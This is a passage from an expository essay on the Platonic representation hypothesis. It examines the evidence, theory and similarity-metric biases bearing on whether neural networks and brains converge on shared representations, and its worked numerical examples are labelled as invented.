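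Not all philosophers accept that severity matters. Mayo (2025) discusses an objection based on the Likelihood Principle, which holds that data bear on hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. On this view, results that a test could have produced but didn't are irrelevant. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) explains some of the disagreement by distinguishing the goal of finding highly probable claims from the goal of finding well-tested ones. The universal claim needs more evidence whichever side is right, because this conclusion also follows from likelihoods alone.

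### When ten matches count as one

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the universal claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and the only alternative is that networks match the brain because they share human-made data. Ten networks trained on the same photographs all match a brain area. This result has a probability of 0.9 if the universal claim is true and 0.8 if the alternative is true.

Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

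(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The ten matches barely favor the universal claim, because they would be almost as likely if the rival claim were true. In this example, the networks share so much that they all match or all fail together, so the matches after the first add no evidence.

Now suppose a researcher mistakes the ten matches for ten independent tests, each with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The researcher would raise the ratio 0.9/0.8 to the tenth power, getting about 3.2 instead of 1.125. They would then conclude that the universal claim has a probability of about 0.45, even though they have no new information to justify the increase.

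An eleventh network, trained on unrelated data, also matches. The probability of this match is 0.7 under the universal claim and 0.1 under the rival claim.

| Evidence | Probability under the universal claim | Probability under the rival | Updated probability of the universal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.20 |
| Ten matches, counted once | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Ten matches, wrongly counted as independent | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
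| Ten matches counted once, then one match with unrelated data | 0.7 for the new match | 0.1 for the new match | 0.66 |

One network trained on unrelated data therefore raises the probability of the universal claim far more than the other ten combined. If this eleventh network had failed to match, the probability would have dropped from 0.22 to about 0.09. Adding more networks trained on the original photographs could not raise it above 0.24, even if the universal claim made their matching certain, as long as the probability of all of them matching was 0.8 under the rival.

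The example makes two simplifications that affect the result. Real networks with different architectures and objectives are not perfect copies, so ten matches might be worth two or three independent tests. Three such tests would raise the probability to 0.26. The figure of 0.1 also assumes that the eleventh network shares nothing else with the others that could explain its match. If it had the same architecture and objective, and these gave it a 0.5 probability of matching even without universality, its match would raise the probability only from 0.22 to 0.28.

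### When varied evidence helps

In philosophy, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the idea that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) challenged it in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, finding that positive results from a single unreliable instrument sometimes confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from several independent ones. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared several strategies for testing a hypothesis with unreliable instruments, including measuring one predicted consequence repeatedly and measuring several different ones.

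The surprising result depends on their model's assumption that an unreliable instrument produces positive reports at random, whatever the truth. An instrument that reported a positive half the time would produce ten in a row only about once in 1,000 runs of ten, so ten in a row suggest that the instrument works. Photographs that reflect human vision, however, would push every network in the same direction rather than make networks match at random, so ten matches with the same training data would not be reassuring in the same way. When Claveau (2013) replaced the random instrument with a systematically biased one, the variety-of-evidence thesis held again for the comparison between fully shared and fully independent sources.

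Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, extended this model to distinguish variety in the sources from variety in the predictions tested. The results below apply their formulas, again with invented inputs, to two positive reports and a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.2. A predicted consequence holds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. A source is reliable with probability 0.6, and an unreliable source is equally likely to be biased in either direction.

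| What the two reports have in common | Updated probability |
|---|---|
| The same source and the same prediction | 0.33 |
| The same prediction but independent sources | 0.40 |
| The same source but different predictions | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.49 |

A single positive report would also give 0.33, so in this model a second report from the same source about the same prediction adds no evidence.

Testing different predictions doesn't always help. If a predicted consequence had a probability of only 0.3 when the hypothesis is true and 0.1 when it is false, the hypothesis would have a probability of 0.27 after two reports from one source on the same prediction, but 0.24 after two reports on different predictions. The second figure is lower because two unlikely successes make it more plausible that the source is biased. Similarly, if tests with an encoding model indicated that a chess program and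 a speech recognizer both predict human visual cortex very well, most neuroscientists would start to doubt the encoding model.

Fully independent sources, however, gave stronger confirmation than fully shared ones in every comparison Claveau and Grenier made between the two. Intermediate cases are more contested. Claveau found that greater independence sometimes weakens confirmation, but Landes (2021) argues in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that these counterexamples disappear with a more natural measure of independence. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. It works best when the sources would not all be wrong for the same reason, and the evidence for universality mostly lacks such sources.

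### Convergent evolution and common descent

Biologists face a similar problem when several species have the same trait. The species may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or their lineages may have evolved it separately (convergent evolution). Separate origins suggest that something in the environment favours the trait, whereas a trait inherited from one ancestor might have arisen only once, by accident.

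Joseph Felsenstein explained what this means for statistics in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). He imagined 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. If the ancestors of the two groups happened to differ in two traits, a plot of all 40 species could show a strong correlation between the traits even if there was none within either group. The correlation would rest on roughly two independent observations, not 40. Felsenstein proposed analysing the differences that arose after lineages split, because the lineages on either side of a split evolve separately.

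Neural networks are also related to one another. Engineers adapt one another's designs and reuse training sets, and some networks start from the weights of an earlier network and so inherit its representations. The 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared may therefore amount to far fewer than 78 independent cases.

Two networks that start from different random weights, by contrast, inherit nothing from each other, so each has to learn its own representation of the photographs. If they agree, they have converged, but in the same environment, like two unrelated lineages that adapt to the same lake. Their agreement shows that training on these photographs tends to produce a certain representation, but not that a system trained on other data would arrive at it.

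Common descent is a serious alternative explanation for similarities between brains. As evidence for shared structure, Ramidi and Scharp cite a study by Cichy and colleagues, who compared brain responses to the same 92 images of objects. Human brain activity resembled activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, at around 66 to 141 milliseconds after an image appeared. The two species may have found the same solution because it is the best one, but they could also have inherited it from a common ancestor. Bosch and colleagues cite evidence that patterns of functional connectivity in the brain reflect the evolutionary hierarchy, and infer that closely related species have more similar representations. If so, agreement between a human and an octopus would be much better evidence of universality than agreement between a human and a macaque.

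A match between a brain and a network has an advantage as evidence for the universal claim, because the two have no common ancestor. But they are not fully independent, since engineers borrowed features such as hierarchical organization from biology, and people supply the training data.

Convergent evolution also shows that agreement can fall far short of universality. Photoreceptors evolved several times independently, yet mantis shrimps have sixteen types and humans have three. Bosch and colleagues attribute such partial convergence to overlapping constraints. Repeated, independent convergence would be strong evidence for a shared core of representations, but the universal claim also requires the representations outside that core to agree.

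Evolutionary biologists mostly can't rerun evolution, but researchers who study neural networks can retrain them under different conditions and find out which changes make the agreement disappear.

### Which claims can be ranked by probability

A claim can never be more probable than something it entails. If the universal claim (U) entails the resemblance version for some kind of network and brain area (R), then every situation in which U is true is one in which R is true, and

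P(R) = P(U) + P(R is true and U is false) ≥ P(U)

Suppose the universal claim, U, has a probability of 0.2, and there is a probability of 0.4 that U is false but convolutional networks resemble the area anyway. The resemblance claim, R, then has a probability of 0.6. R remains at least as probable as U whatever the evidence, provided both are updated on the same evidence. Evidence that makes U 90 per cent probable must therefore make R at least 90 per cent probable, but evidence that does the same for R can leave U less probable.

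The universal claim entails a claim about one kind of network and one brain area only if two conditions hold. First, nearly all networks of that kind must be capable enough for the universal claim to cover them, so it entails nothing about untrained networks. Second, sharing most representations with the brain must guarantee resemblance to that particular area, on the metric and stimuli in question. For example, a network could share most of what a brain represents and still have nothing like the area that controls breathing.

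Where the conditions hold, the universal claim can be true only if many resemblance versions are all true. If ten of them each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.6 if they are independent, and could be as low as 0.5 if they are not. Universal convergence can't be more probable than universal agreement, because it includes that agreement and adds a claim about its cause.

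The universal claim does not entail the contrastive version, and a strict universal claim contradicts it. If all capable networks shared everything that the area represents, architecture could not give one kind of network an advantage. If networks share only most of their representations, small advantages are still possible, and the two claims conflict only when the advantage is too large to be consistent with that much sharing.

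The universal claim and the contrastive version contradict each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, but either could be the more probable. Both could be improbable, since all kinds of network might resemble the brain area equally badly. Evidence that different architectures score alike therefore counts against the contrastive version but doesn't necessarily support the universal claim.

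The universal claim needs more evidence than the contrastive version because it covers more. The contrastive version concerns a few named kinds of network and one brain area, and researchers can train all the networks on the same photographs with the same objective. If one kind still scores higher, the training data can't explain the gap. Shared data, which weaken the case for universality, are therefore a useful control in an experiment on architecture. To support the universal claim, an experimenter also has to vary the data, the senses and the goals.

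The contrastive version can still be hard to establish, because similarity scores sometimes fail to identify which architecture produced the data. A contrastive claim chosen at random is also unlikely to be true, since there are many possible pairings of network and brain area and most may be wrong. The universal claim therefore needs a wider range of evidence but is not necessarily less probable than a contrastive one.

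### The case for bold claims

Popper accepted that claims with more content are less probable, and he counted this in their favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that science should value informative theories because they predict more and are easier to test. By this standard the universal claim is a good one. It rules out much more than the resemblance version does, and a capable system that represented the world very differently would be a clear counterexample.

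Passing a test that a modest claim would also pass supports a bold claim no more than it supports the modest one, though Popper was right that bold claims are open to more tests. If a hypothesis entails a result, observing that result divides the hypothesis's probability by the result's prior probability. The earlier figures were 0.2 for the universal claim and 0.6 for the resemblance version. Suppose both entail a match in a new set of convolutional networks, and the match had a prior probability of 0.8. Observing it would multiply both probabilities by 1.25, raising the universal claim to 0.25 and the resemblance version to 0.75.

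The universal claim can gain more support only from a test about which the resemblance version makes no prediction. Suppose the universal claim also entails that a network trained on echoes will match, and that the probability of a match is 0.4. A match would raise the probability of the universal claim from 0.25 to about 0.63, and a failure would refute it. Either result would leave the resemblance version at 0.75.

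These numbers are invented, and no real experiment would be so decisive. Researchers might disagree about whether the echo network was capable enough, or they might limit the universal claim to systems with similar inputs. Limiting the claim would protect it from refutation but also make its successes less impressive. Popper's argument is a good reason to test the universal claim on unusual systems soon, but it doesn't make the many matches between familiar networks and the brain a reason to believe the claim.

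## Why convergence might or might not be expected

Strong theoretical reasons to expect convergence could make the universal claim credible even before researchers had tested many unusual systems. Several groups have proposed such reasons, some as informal arguments and some as theorems. Most show that systems will agree if they already share something, such as a task, a body of data or a learning algorithm. Researchers disagree mainly about how much capable systems share to begin with.

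### Many tasks, large networks and simple solutions

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge. One is that a representation must meet more requirements to serve more tasks. A network that only needs to tell day from night could represent the average brightness of a photograph, the colour of the sky or whether the street lamps are lit. If it must also recognize faces, read signs and judge distances, far fewer representations will work. Each additional training example also adds a constraint, and some common objectives amount to many tasks at once. Predicting the next word of any text, for example, can require arithmetic, geography and grammar.

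Larger networks may also converge because they have more capacity. A small network may be unable to implement the best representation, so two small networks can learn different compromises. Larger networks are more likely to be able to implement it, and if two of them both learn it, they have the same representation.

But a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, so a network with a billion weights might arrive at a needlessly complicated representation of its own. The third reason is meant to address this problem. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly. Engineers add some of this bias deliberately, for example by penalizing large weights during training, but some of it appears without any penalty.

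The argument from capacity therefore works only if there is a single best representation, or if the bias towards simplicity picks the same one from many equally good ones. In the argument from many tasks, each added task narrows the representations a system can use, but two systems will narrow towards the same one only if their tasks are alike. A bat and a person both have to do many things well, but getting better at catching moths in the dark would not bring the bat's representation closer to one suited to reading.

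Ramidi and Scharp object that all three reasons explain why agreement might increase, but not why there is any agreement at all. Size can even produce agreement without any learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) mentions simplified networks whose units have random weights. In such a network, the similarity between two stimuli is an average over the units, so by the law of large numbers, two very wide networks of the same design will have nearly the same average. They would score close to 1 on CKA although neither had learned anything.

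### The idealized mathematical argument

Huh and colleagues also argue mathematically that networks with different kinds of data would reach the endpoint they propose, in which the similarity between two events equals their PMI plus a constant. The argument has four steps:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events. A camera, a microphone or a writer turns each event into exactly one observation, and no two events produce the same observation.
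2. A contrastive network receives pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments and others from unrelated ones. The network learns to tell them apart using the dot product of the two representations, which multiplies them unit by unit and adds up the results.
3. The best possible guess depends on how much more often the two observations occur close together than they would by chance. For a perfectly trained network f and observations a and b, the dot product f(a) · f(b) therefore equals PMI(a, b) + c, where c is the same for all pairs.
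4. Since events and observations correspond one to one, two images occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do two sentences. The PMI values are the same for both kinds of data, so both networks end up with the same similarities.

The argument also assumes enough data, successful optimization and a world regular enough for a network to represent the PMI values exactly.

To check the idea on real data, Huh and colleagues derived a representation of colours from how often the colours occur together in a collection of small photographs, and compared it with the representations that language models learn from text. Both roughly matched a standard map of how similar people perceive colours to be. This fits the argument, but colour is a favourable case, because photographs and texts both contain a lot of information about it and people produced both.

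Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, identify four gaps between the argument and real networks:

- The PMI values may differ between datasets and between kinds of data.
- Real representations have at most about 4,000 dimensions, whereas the PMI table covers billions of data points. A network could reproduce the table only if it had a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does.
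- Many contrastive networks also learn how strongly to scale their similarities. This changes the optimum, so the similarities no longer equal PMI plus a constant.
- The argument concerns contrastive networks, and its relevance to language models and many image models is unclear.

The first gap matters most for the universal claim. If the PMI values differ between two kinds of data, the same mathematics predicts that even networks trained perfectly on each kind will still have different representations.

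Bangachev and colleagues suggest that networks instead represent the same attributes for each thing. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is a tourist attraction and transport infrastructure. In their model, a representation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the thing's attributes. The weights and directions depend on the network's architecture and training, and scarce data add noise. The same stimuli would then be close neighbours in any two good networks, because neighbours have many attributes in common, but the overall geometry could differ. Gröger and colleagues found this pattern in real networks.

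The model also implies that networks should agree more about things that are common in their training data. In tests with English words, alignment between language models and text-embedding models was higher for more frequent words. However, the model leaves open whether the attributes reflect the world or human interests, and the attribute "tourist attraction" clearly reflects human interests.

### Contravariance

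Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins introduced the principle of contravariance in 2024. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer and more alike its solutions are. Huh and colleagues cite it as an earlier version of their argument from many tasks. Cao and Yamins did not define difficulty or the number of solutions mathematically, but *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves theorems based on the idea.

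The theorems concern two similarly built networks, A and B, whose layers alternate between a linear step (a weighted sum) and a nonlinear one. They compare the values of the units just before the nonlinear step, and they distinguish two kinds of alignment:

- **Weak alignment** means that an affine map turns A's values into B's. For every input x, z_B(x) = T · z_A(x) + a, where T is a fixed table of weights and a is a fixed list of numbers. The map must also keep different patterns different.
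- **Strong alignment** means that each unit in A has its own partner in B, with the same value up to multiplication by a constant.

Weak alignment at one layer does not imply strong alignment. In the earlier example of a cat, dog, car and truck, the brain's patterns were a rotation of the network's, so the two systems were weakly aligned even though neither neuron matched a unit. But suppose both systems then apply ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero.

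| Picture | Neurons 1 and 2 after ReLU | Units 1 and 2 after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.4, 2.2 | 2, 1 |
| Dog | 2.0, 1.0 | 2, 0 |
| Car | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Truck | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The car and the truck now have identical patterns in the brain but different patterns in the network. If the network's next layer gives any weight to unit 2, it will respond differently to the car and the truck, which the brain's next layer can't do. The two systems are then no longer weakly aligned.

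Yamins and Nayebi prove the general version of this result. If networks A and B are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every unit in use in A's earlier layer must have its own partner in B. A ReLU unit is in use if its value is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and it has a nonzero weight into the next layer.

A harder task forces a network to use more of its units. Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of units that any network of this general design must use there to perform the task well enough. Then

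share of A's units that have a partner in B ≥ m/d

If a task requires a network to use 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60 per cent of the layer's units must match. If the layer had 1,000 units and the task still required only 60, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 6 per cent.

The guarantee's strength in practice depends on m, which Yamins and Nayebi do not estimate for any real network. They suspect that m/d is often moderate or high, partly because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the additional units are useful. Researchers could check this by removing units or narrowing a layer until performance drops.

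### How matching spreads backwards

That theorem assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers. Another theorem assumes it at only one late layer and derives it for the earlier layers. Each network computes the values at the late layer as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. If there is essentially only one way to do this, both networks must have the same units in the previous layer. Those units are also weighted sums of outputs from the layer before, so the same argument applies one layer further back. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

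The argument assumes that the networks are minimal and generic. In a minimal network, no layer has redundant units, such as two copies of the same unit. Without this assumption, one network could contain extra units that have no counterpart in the other. In a generic network, the weights are not one of the rare exact combinations for which the theorem fails. These combinations have measure zero, so a network with randomly chosen weights would almost never have one.

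Neither assumption is certain to hold. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains are close to minimal because saving energy is an evolutionary advantage, but nobody has established this. Training also doesn't choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would favour the exceptional combinations, but they leave the question open.

Real networks match only approximately at the late layer, and errors can grow on the way back. In the approximate version of the theorem, the share of units that match with an accuracy of at least θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, is no less than

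1 − (e² × L² × L² × …) / ((1 − θ)² × d)

Here e is the mismatch at the late layer, and L is the largest factor by which the mismatch can grow in one step back. The formula includes one factor of L² for each step. With invented values of 0.1 for e, 2 for L, 0.9 for θ and 100 for d, at least 96 per cent of units must match one layer back. The guarantee falls to 36 per cent three layers back, and four layers back the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for real architectures, so it is unclear how far back the guarantee reaches in practice.

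A 2025 experiment by Imran Thobani and colleagues gives the idea some support. They trained several copies of a convolutional network from different random starting weights. The copies were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinear step, less aligned after it, and more aligned again at the next layer. If the nonlinear steps had made no difference to the task, the copies could have stayed aligned throughout.

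### What a shared task can and cannot explain

The zippering theorem assumes that an affine map connects two networks' representations at a late layer. Networks that compute the same function meet this condition at their outputs, but networks that only perform equally well may not. For example, two classifiers that each label 90 per cent of photographs correctly can make mistakes on different photographs. No affine map would connect the outputs of a network that names objects with those of a network that steers a car, so the theorem implies nothing about whether their internal layers match.

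Contravariance is therefore a reason to expect convergence among systems that solve the same hard task, but not across all tasks. Yamins and Nayebi make the same distinction. They describe the Platonic hypothesis as a claim about solutions to different tasks in the same underlying world. They say that it guarantees much less alignment and that its support is still mostly empirical.

They also conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. Applying this to a particular brain area requires knowing which task the area shares with the network. Networks often learn to classify photographs, but people also use sight to walk, reach for things and read faces. And since the theorems compare networks with similar designs, they don't show that a convolutional network and a transformer must converge, even on the same task.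 The theorems are therefore compatible with both versions of the architecture-specific claim.

### The Umwelt hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues base their Umwelt hypothesis on the idea that representations are compromises between constraints, so no single representation is best for all systems. More detail is not always better. A human brain that processed the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would have to be about ten times larger. An animal may only need to detect a blurred shape to escape a predator, and processing a sharper image could take too long. A hunting tiger needs to represent where its prey is, but does not need to simulate every particle in it.

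An artificial network's constraints include its architecture, training data and objective. The hypothesis predicts that systems with similar constraints will arrive at similar representations, forming several clusters, each with its own good solution. Universal convergence instead predicts a single cluster of capable systems, with less capable ones scattered around it.

Bosch and colleagues argue that existing studies find striking agreement because researchers have mostly sampled one cluster. Engineers used human-made photographs and categories, and tailored even the label-free objectives to tasks people care about. Many architectures also have features inspired by the human visual system, such as a layout that preserves the positions of things in the image. Huh and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could lead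 to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

A defender of universality could reply that a large enough network would combine every Umwelt into one representation. Bosch and colleagues predict that such a network would need a way to select relevant information, and that only parts of it would resemble any one animal's representation. An encoding model might then score highly for every species while CKA stayed low for all of them.

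The Umwelt hypothesis is hard to test because, after an experiment, researchers can nearly always attribute agreement to a constraint that two systems share and disagreement to one that they don't. Bosch and colleagues even allow constraints to overlap "on a deeper structural level" when the systems look very different. The hypothesis makes risky predictions only if researchers specify beforehand which constraints matter and how much they overlap between the systems.

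Contravariance fits the Umwelt hypothesis at least as well as it fits the universal claim. The theorems show that systems constrained by the same hard task will agree if the other assumptions hold. Whether this agreement extends to all capable systems depends on whether their tasks have enough in common, which the two sides dispute.

### Shared data

The shared-data explanation is narrower than the Umwelt hypothesis because it attributes the agreement to the training data alone. Ramidi and Scharp illustrate this with an example from Anders Søgaard. People who talk about a hiking trip tend to use the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they encounter those things together. Their photographs would show the same combinations. A language model and a vision model could therefore learn the same structure from the patterns in human experience.

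Simon and colleagues note that many kinds of images and sounds have similar statistics, including patterns that recur at different scales. Networks that exploit these regularities might resemble one another even if nobody had selected their data. But such general statistics probably explain agreement on simple features, such as edges, better than agreement on categories, such as dogs.

### Shared learning algorithms

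Most of these networks also learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative. SGD repeatedly picks a few training examples at random and slightly changes the weights to reduce the error on them. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that SGD can itself produce alignment.

Their proof concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. These networks can perform equally well with very different representations. If you triple one unit's activity and divide the next layer's weights for that unit by three, the output stays the same, but in the earlier example, tripling a unit lowered CKA from 1 to 0.62. Infinitely many such changes are possible, so almost all of the deep linear networks that perform equally well are not aligned with one another.

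SGD still favours some of these networks over others. Because it takes steps of a finite size based on random examples, it approximately minimizes not just the error but

average error + η × average squared gradient

where η is the step size and the gradient measures how steeply the error changes with the weights. Suppose that the activity of a layer is multiplied by c, and that the next layer's weights are divided by c to compensate. The part of the squared gradient that comes from the layer's own weights shrinks by a factor of c², and the part that comes from the next layer's weights grows by the same factor. If the two parts were originally 16 and 1, their sum becomes

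16/c² + c²

The squared gradient is 17 when c is 1 and reaches its minimum of 8 when c is 2. Networks with the same output can therefore have different squared gradients, and SGD drifts towards those with the smallest.

Ziyin and Chuang prove that every layer of every network that reaches such a minimum has the same representation, up to rotation and overall scaling. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and each receives a different linear scrambling of the inputs. An earlier paper, *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), demonstrates this with two deep linear networks trained on differently scrambled images of handwritten digits. Every pair of layers became perfectly aligned.

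In this model, the structure of the data can't explain the alignment by itself, because unaligned networks would fit the data just as well. The learning algorithm can't explain it by itself either. Apart from the scrambling, both networks receive the same inputs and the same correct answers. Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that networks trained on completely unrelated data do not align. The result also fails if the errors that remain after training depend on the input, as they often would with real data.

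Bangachev and colleagues consider the linear model too simple to explain alignment between practical networks. If all layers had the same representation, a deep network would be equivalent to one with a single layer. In real networks, early and late layers differ. Yamins and Nayebi point out that these layers tend to match different stages of the visual system.

The proof does cast some doubt on genericity. Aligned networks are a vanishingly small fraction of the good solutions, yet SGD still reaches them. The contravariance theorems don't apply to linear networks, but if training can reach very rare combinations of weights in these networks, it might also reach the exceptional combinations for which zippering fails in others.

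Ramidi and Scharp suggest a similar explanation for agreement between different kinds of human data. The visual cortex takes part in reading Braille in blind people, and auditory regions respond to visual stimuli in deaf people. The brain may therefore organize all kinds of input in much the same way, and the texts, images and recordings that people produce could reflect this. Explaining agreement between brains and networks by a shared algorithm would also require evidence that the brain learns with a bias similar to that of SGD.

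### Where the predictions differ

Several of these causes could operate at once, but researchers can separate them by changing one condition and holding the others fixed. The table lists what each account predicts for the alignment between two capable networks. In the first three columns, the networks differ only in the way described. "Universal convergence" includes the revision by Huh and colleagues, in which the information the inputs share limits the alignment.

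| Account | Different learning algorithms | One network's data selected by people, the other's not, but with the same information | Same photographs, very different goals | Different senses and goals, with both networks growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal convergence | High | High | Rises as each network learns more tasks | Rises until shared information limits it |
| Contravariance | High if the task is hard and the networks are minimal | High if the outputs still agree | No prediction | No prediction |
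| Umwelt hypothesis | Fairly high, since most constraints overlap | Lower, to the extent that the selection matters | Lower, with systematic differences | Levels off, with systematic differences |
| Shared human-made data | High | Low | High | Low unless both networks have human-made data |
| Shared learning algorithm | Low | High | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

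## How similarity scores can mislead

Researchers can test these predictions only if a high score means that two systems share structure and a low score means that they don't, but neither is guaranteed. Two tables of random numbers can score 0.8 on CKA, while two networks that compute the same function can score 0.6.

### Chance similarity in wide networks

Suppose two networks have 1,000 units each and respond to 1,001 stimuli with independent random numbers. They share nothing, so an ideal metric would give a score near 0. But over a limited number of stimuli, unrelated units are always slightly correlated by accident. CKA's numerator adds up the squares of these accidental relationships for all million pairs of units, and squares can't cancel out. Gröger and colleagues prove that if every unit has a variance of 1, the squared covariances add up, on average, to

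d_x × d_y / (n − 1)

where d_x and d_y are the numbers of units and n is the number of stimuli. In this case the sum is 1,000, and after CKA's rescaling the score is about 0.5. For two random networks with d units each, the score is roughly d/(n + d), which approaches 1 as the networks get wider.

The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours does not depend on width. With 1,024 stimuli, each stimulus has 1,023 possible neighbours. If two systems are unrelated, each of a stimulus's 10 nearest neighbours in one system has a 10/1,023 chance of being among its 10 nearest in the other, so the expected score is about 0.01.

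| Units in each network | CKA by chance, 1,024 stimuli | Mutual nearest neighbours by chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Units in real networks are correlated, so the chance level of CKA is usually lower than in the table, but it still rises with width. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 images to compare trained vision networks from the same family that differed only in width. The score needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two networks being compared (a correlation of 0.88).

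Width also inflates the scores of networks that really are similar. In a very wide random representation, each stimulus is similar to itself and almost equally dissimilar to all the others, so the similarity tables of all such representations look alike. RSA ignores each stimulus's similarity to itself, and its chance level stays near 0. A debiased version of CKA leaves out the same entries. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that the bias is worst with few stimuli and many dimensions, a combination common in brain data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that several studies that used CKA to compare brains with networks did not specify that they had used the debiased version.

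### Picking the best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond. Many therefore compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. The highest of many scores tends to be high even if they differ only by chance.

Scoring two networks by their most similar pair of layers favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs to choose from. Suppose chance scores follow a bell curve. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs of layers, and the highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, which raises that average to about 3.2 standard deviations. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller, but deeper networks still have one.

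Large networks are usually wider and deeper than small ones, and both differences can make alignment appear to rise with size. The Platonic hypothesis predicts this same rise.

### Correcting scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score would be if the two systems had nothing to do with each other:

1. Compute the score s in the usual way.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that the response to a photograph of a dog might now sit beside the response to a caption about a bridge. Compute the score again, and repeat this a few hundred times with new shuffles.
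3. Sort all the scores, including the original, and find the threshold τ that at most 5 per cent of them exceed.
4. If s is no higher than τ, set the corrected score to 0. Otherwise, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so a perfect match still scores 1.

Shuffling preserves each network's width and its overall pattern of activity but removes any connection between the two systems. To correct for the choice of layers, the researcher applies each shuffle to all the layers of one network, searches all the layer pairs again and records the highest score.

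The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a pair of wide networks has a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80, while a pair of narrow networks has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.25 for the wide pair and 0.50 for the narrow pair.

### The Platonic trend after correction

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' main comparison, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They combined language models from three families with vision models from five, making 204 pairs. For each metric, they calculated how strongly the alignment score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after the correction.

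| Metric | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The conclusion that corrected CKA shows no systematic increase with model size is a little strong for linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains, but it describes debiased CKA well. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of metric, so the correction mainly removed the evidence that overall similarity grows with model size.

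Vision and language models place the same stimuli close together, but apparently not at the same distances from each other. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between close neighbours, most pairs of models scored no better than chance.

Gröger and colleagues say that their Aristotelian hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. If two networks agreed on the whole geometry, they would also agree on neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. Their results support this weaker claim but provide little evidence for the stronger one. "Refinement" is a fair description, because present networks might be too limited to show global convergence. But rising CKA scores were part of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, and they now support it much less.

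### What happens with millions of stimuli

Mutual nearest neighbours can overstate agreement when the dataset is small. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so two systems could agree on it because there is no better alternative. In a much larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model.

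*Back into Plato's Cave* tests how the number of candidates affects the similarity score between a vision model and a language model, which is the average share of a query's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. With the same 1,024 queries, increasing the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million lowered the score from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. The chance level also fell, to less than one in a million for k = 10, so the remaining agreement is not accidental. But with 15 million candidates, the two models' nearest neighbours were almost entirely different.

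The score doesn't always fall sharply as the set grows. Between two language models of different sizes, it stayed at about 0.6 with k = 1 as the set grew to a million items. The score between vision and language models also stayed stable when k was kept at 1 per cent of the set's size. In a set of a million, that means comparing each item's 10,000 nearest neighbours, which tests agreement about broad categories.

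This changes how to interpret the result that survived the shuffling correction. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement may be agreement about broad categories. On a million pairs, the trend towards better alignment in stronger language models likewise disappeared with k = 10 and reappeared with k at 1 per cent.

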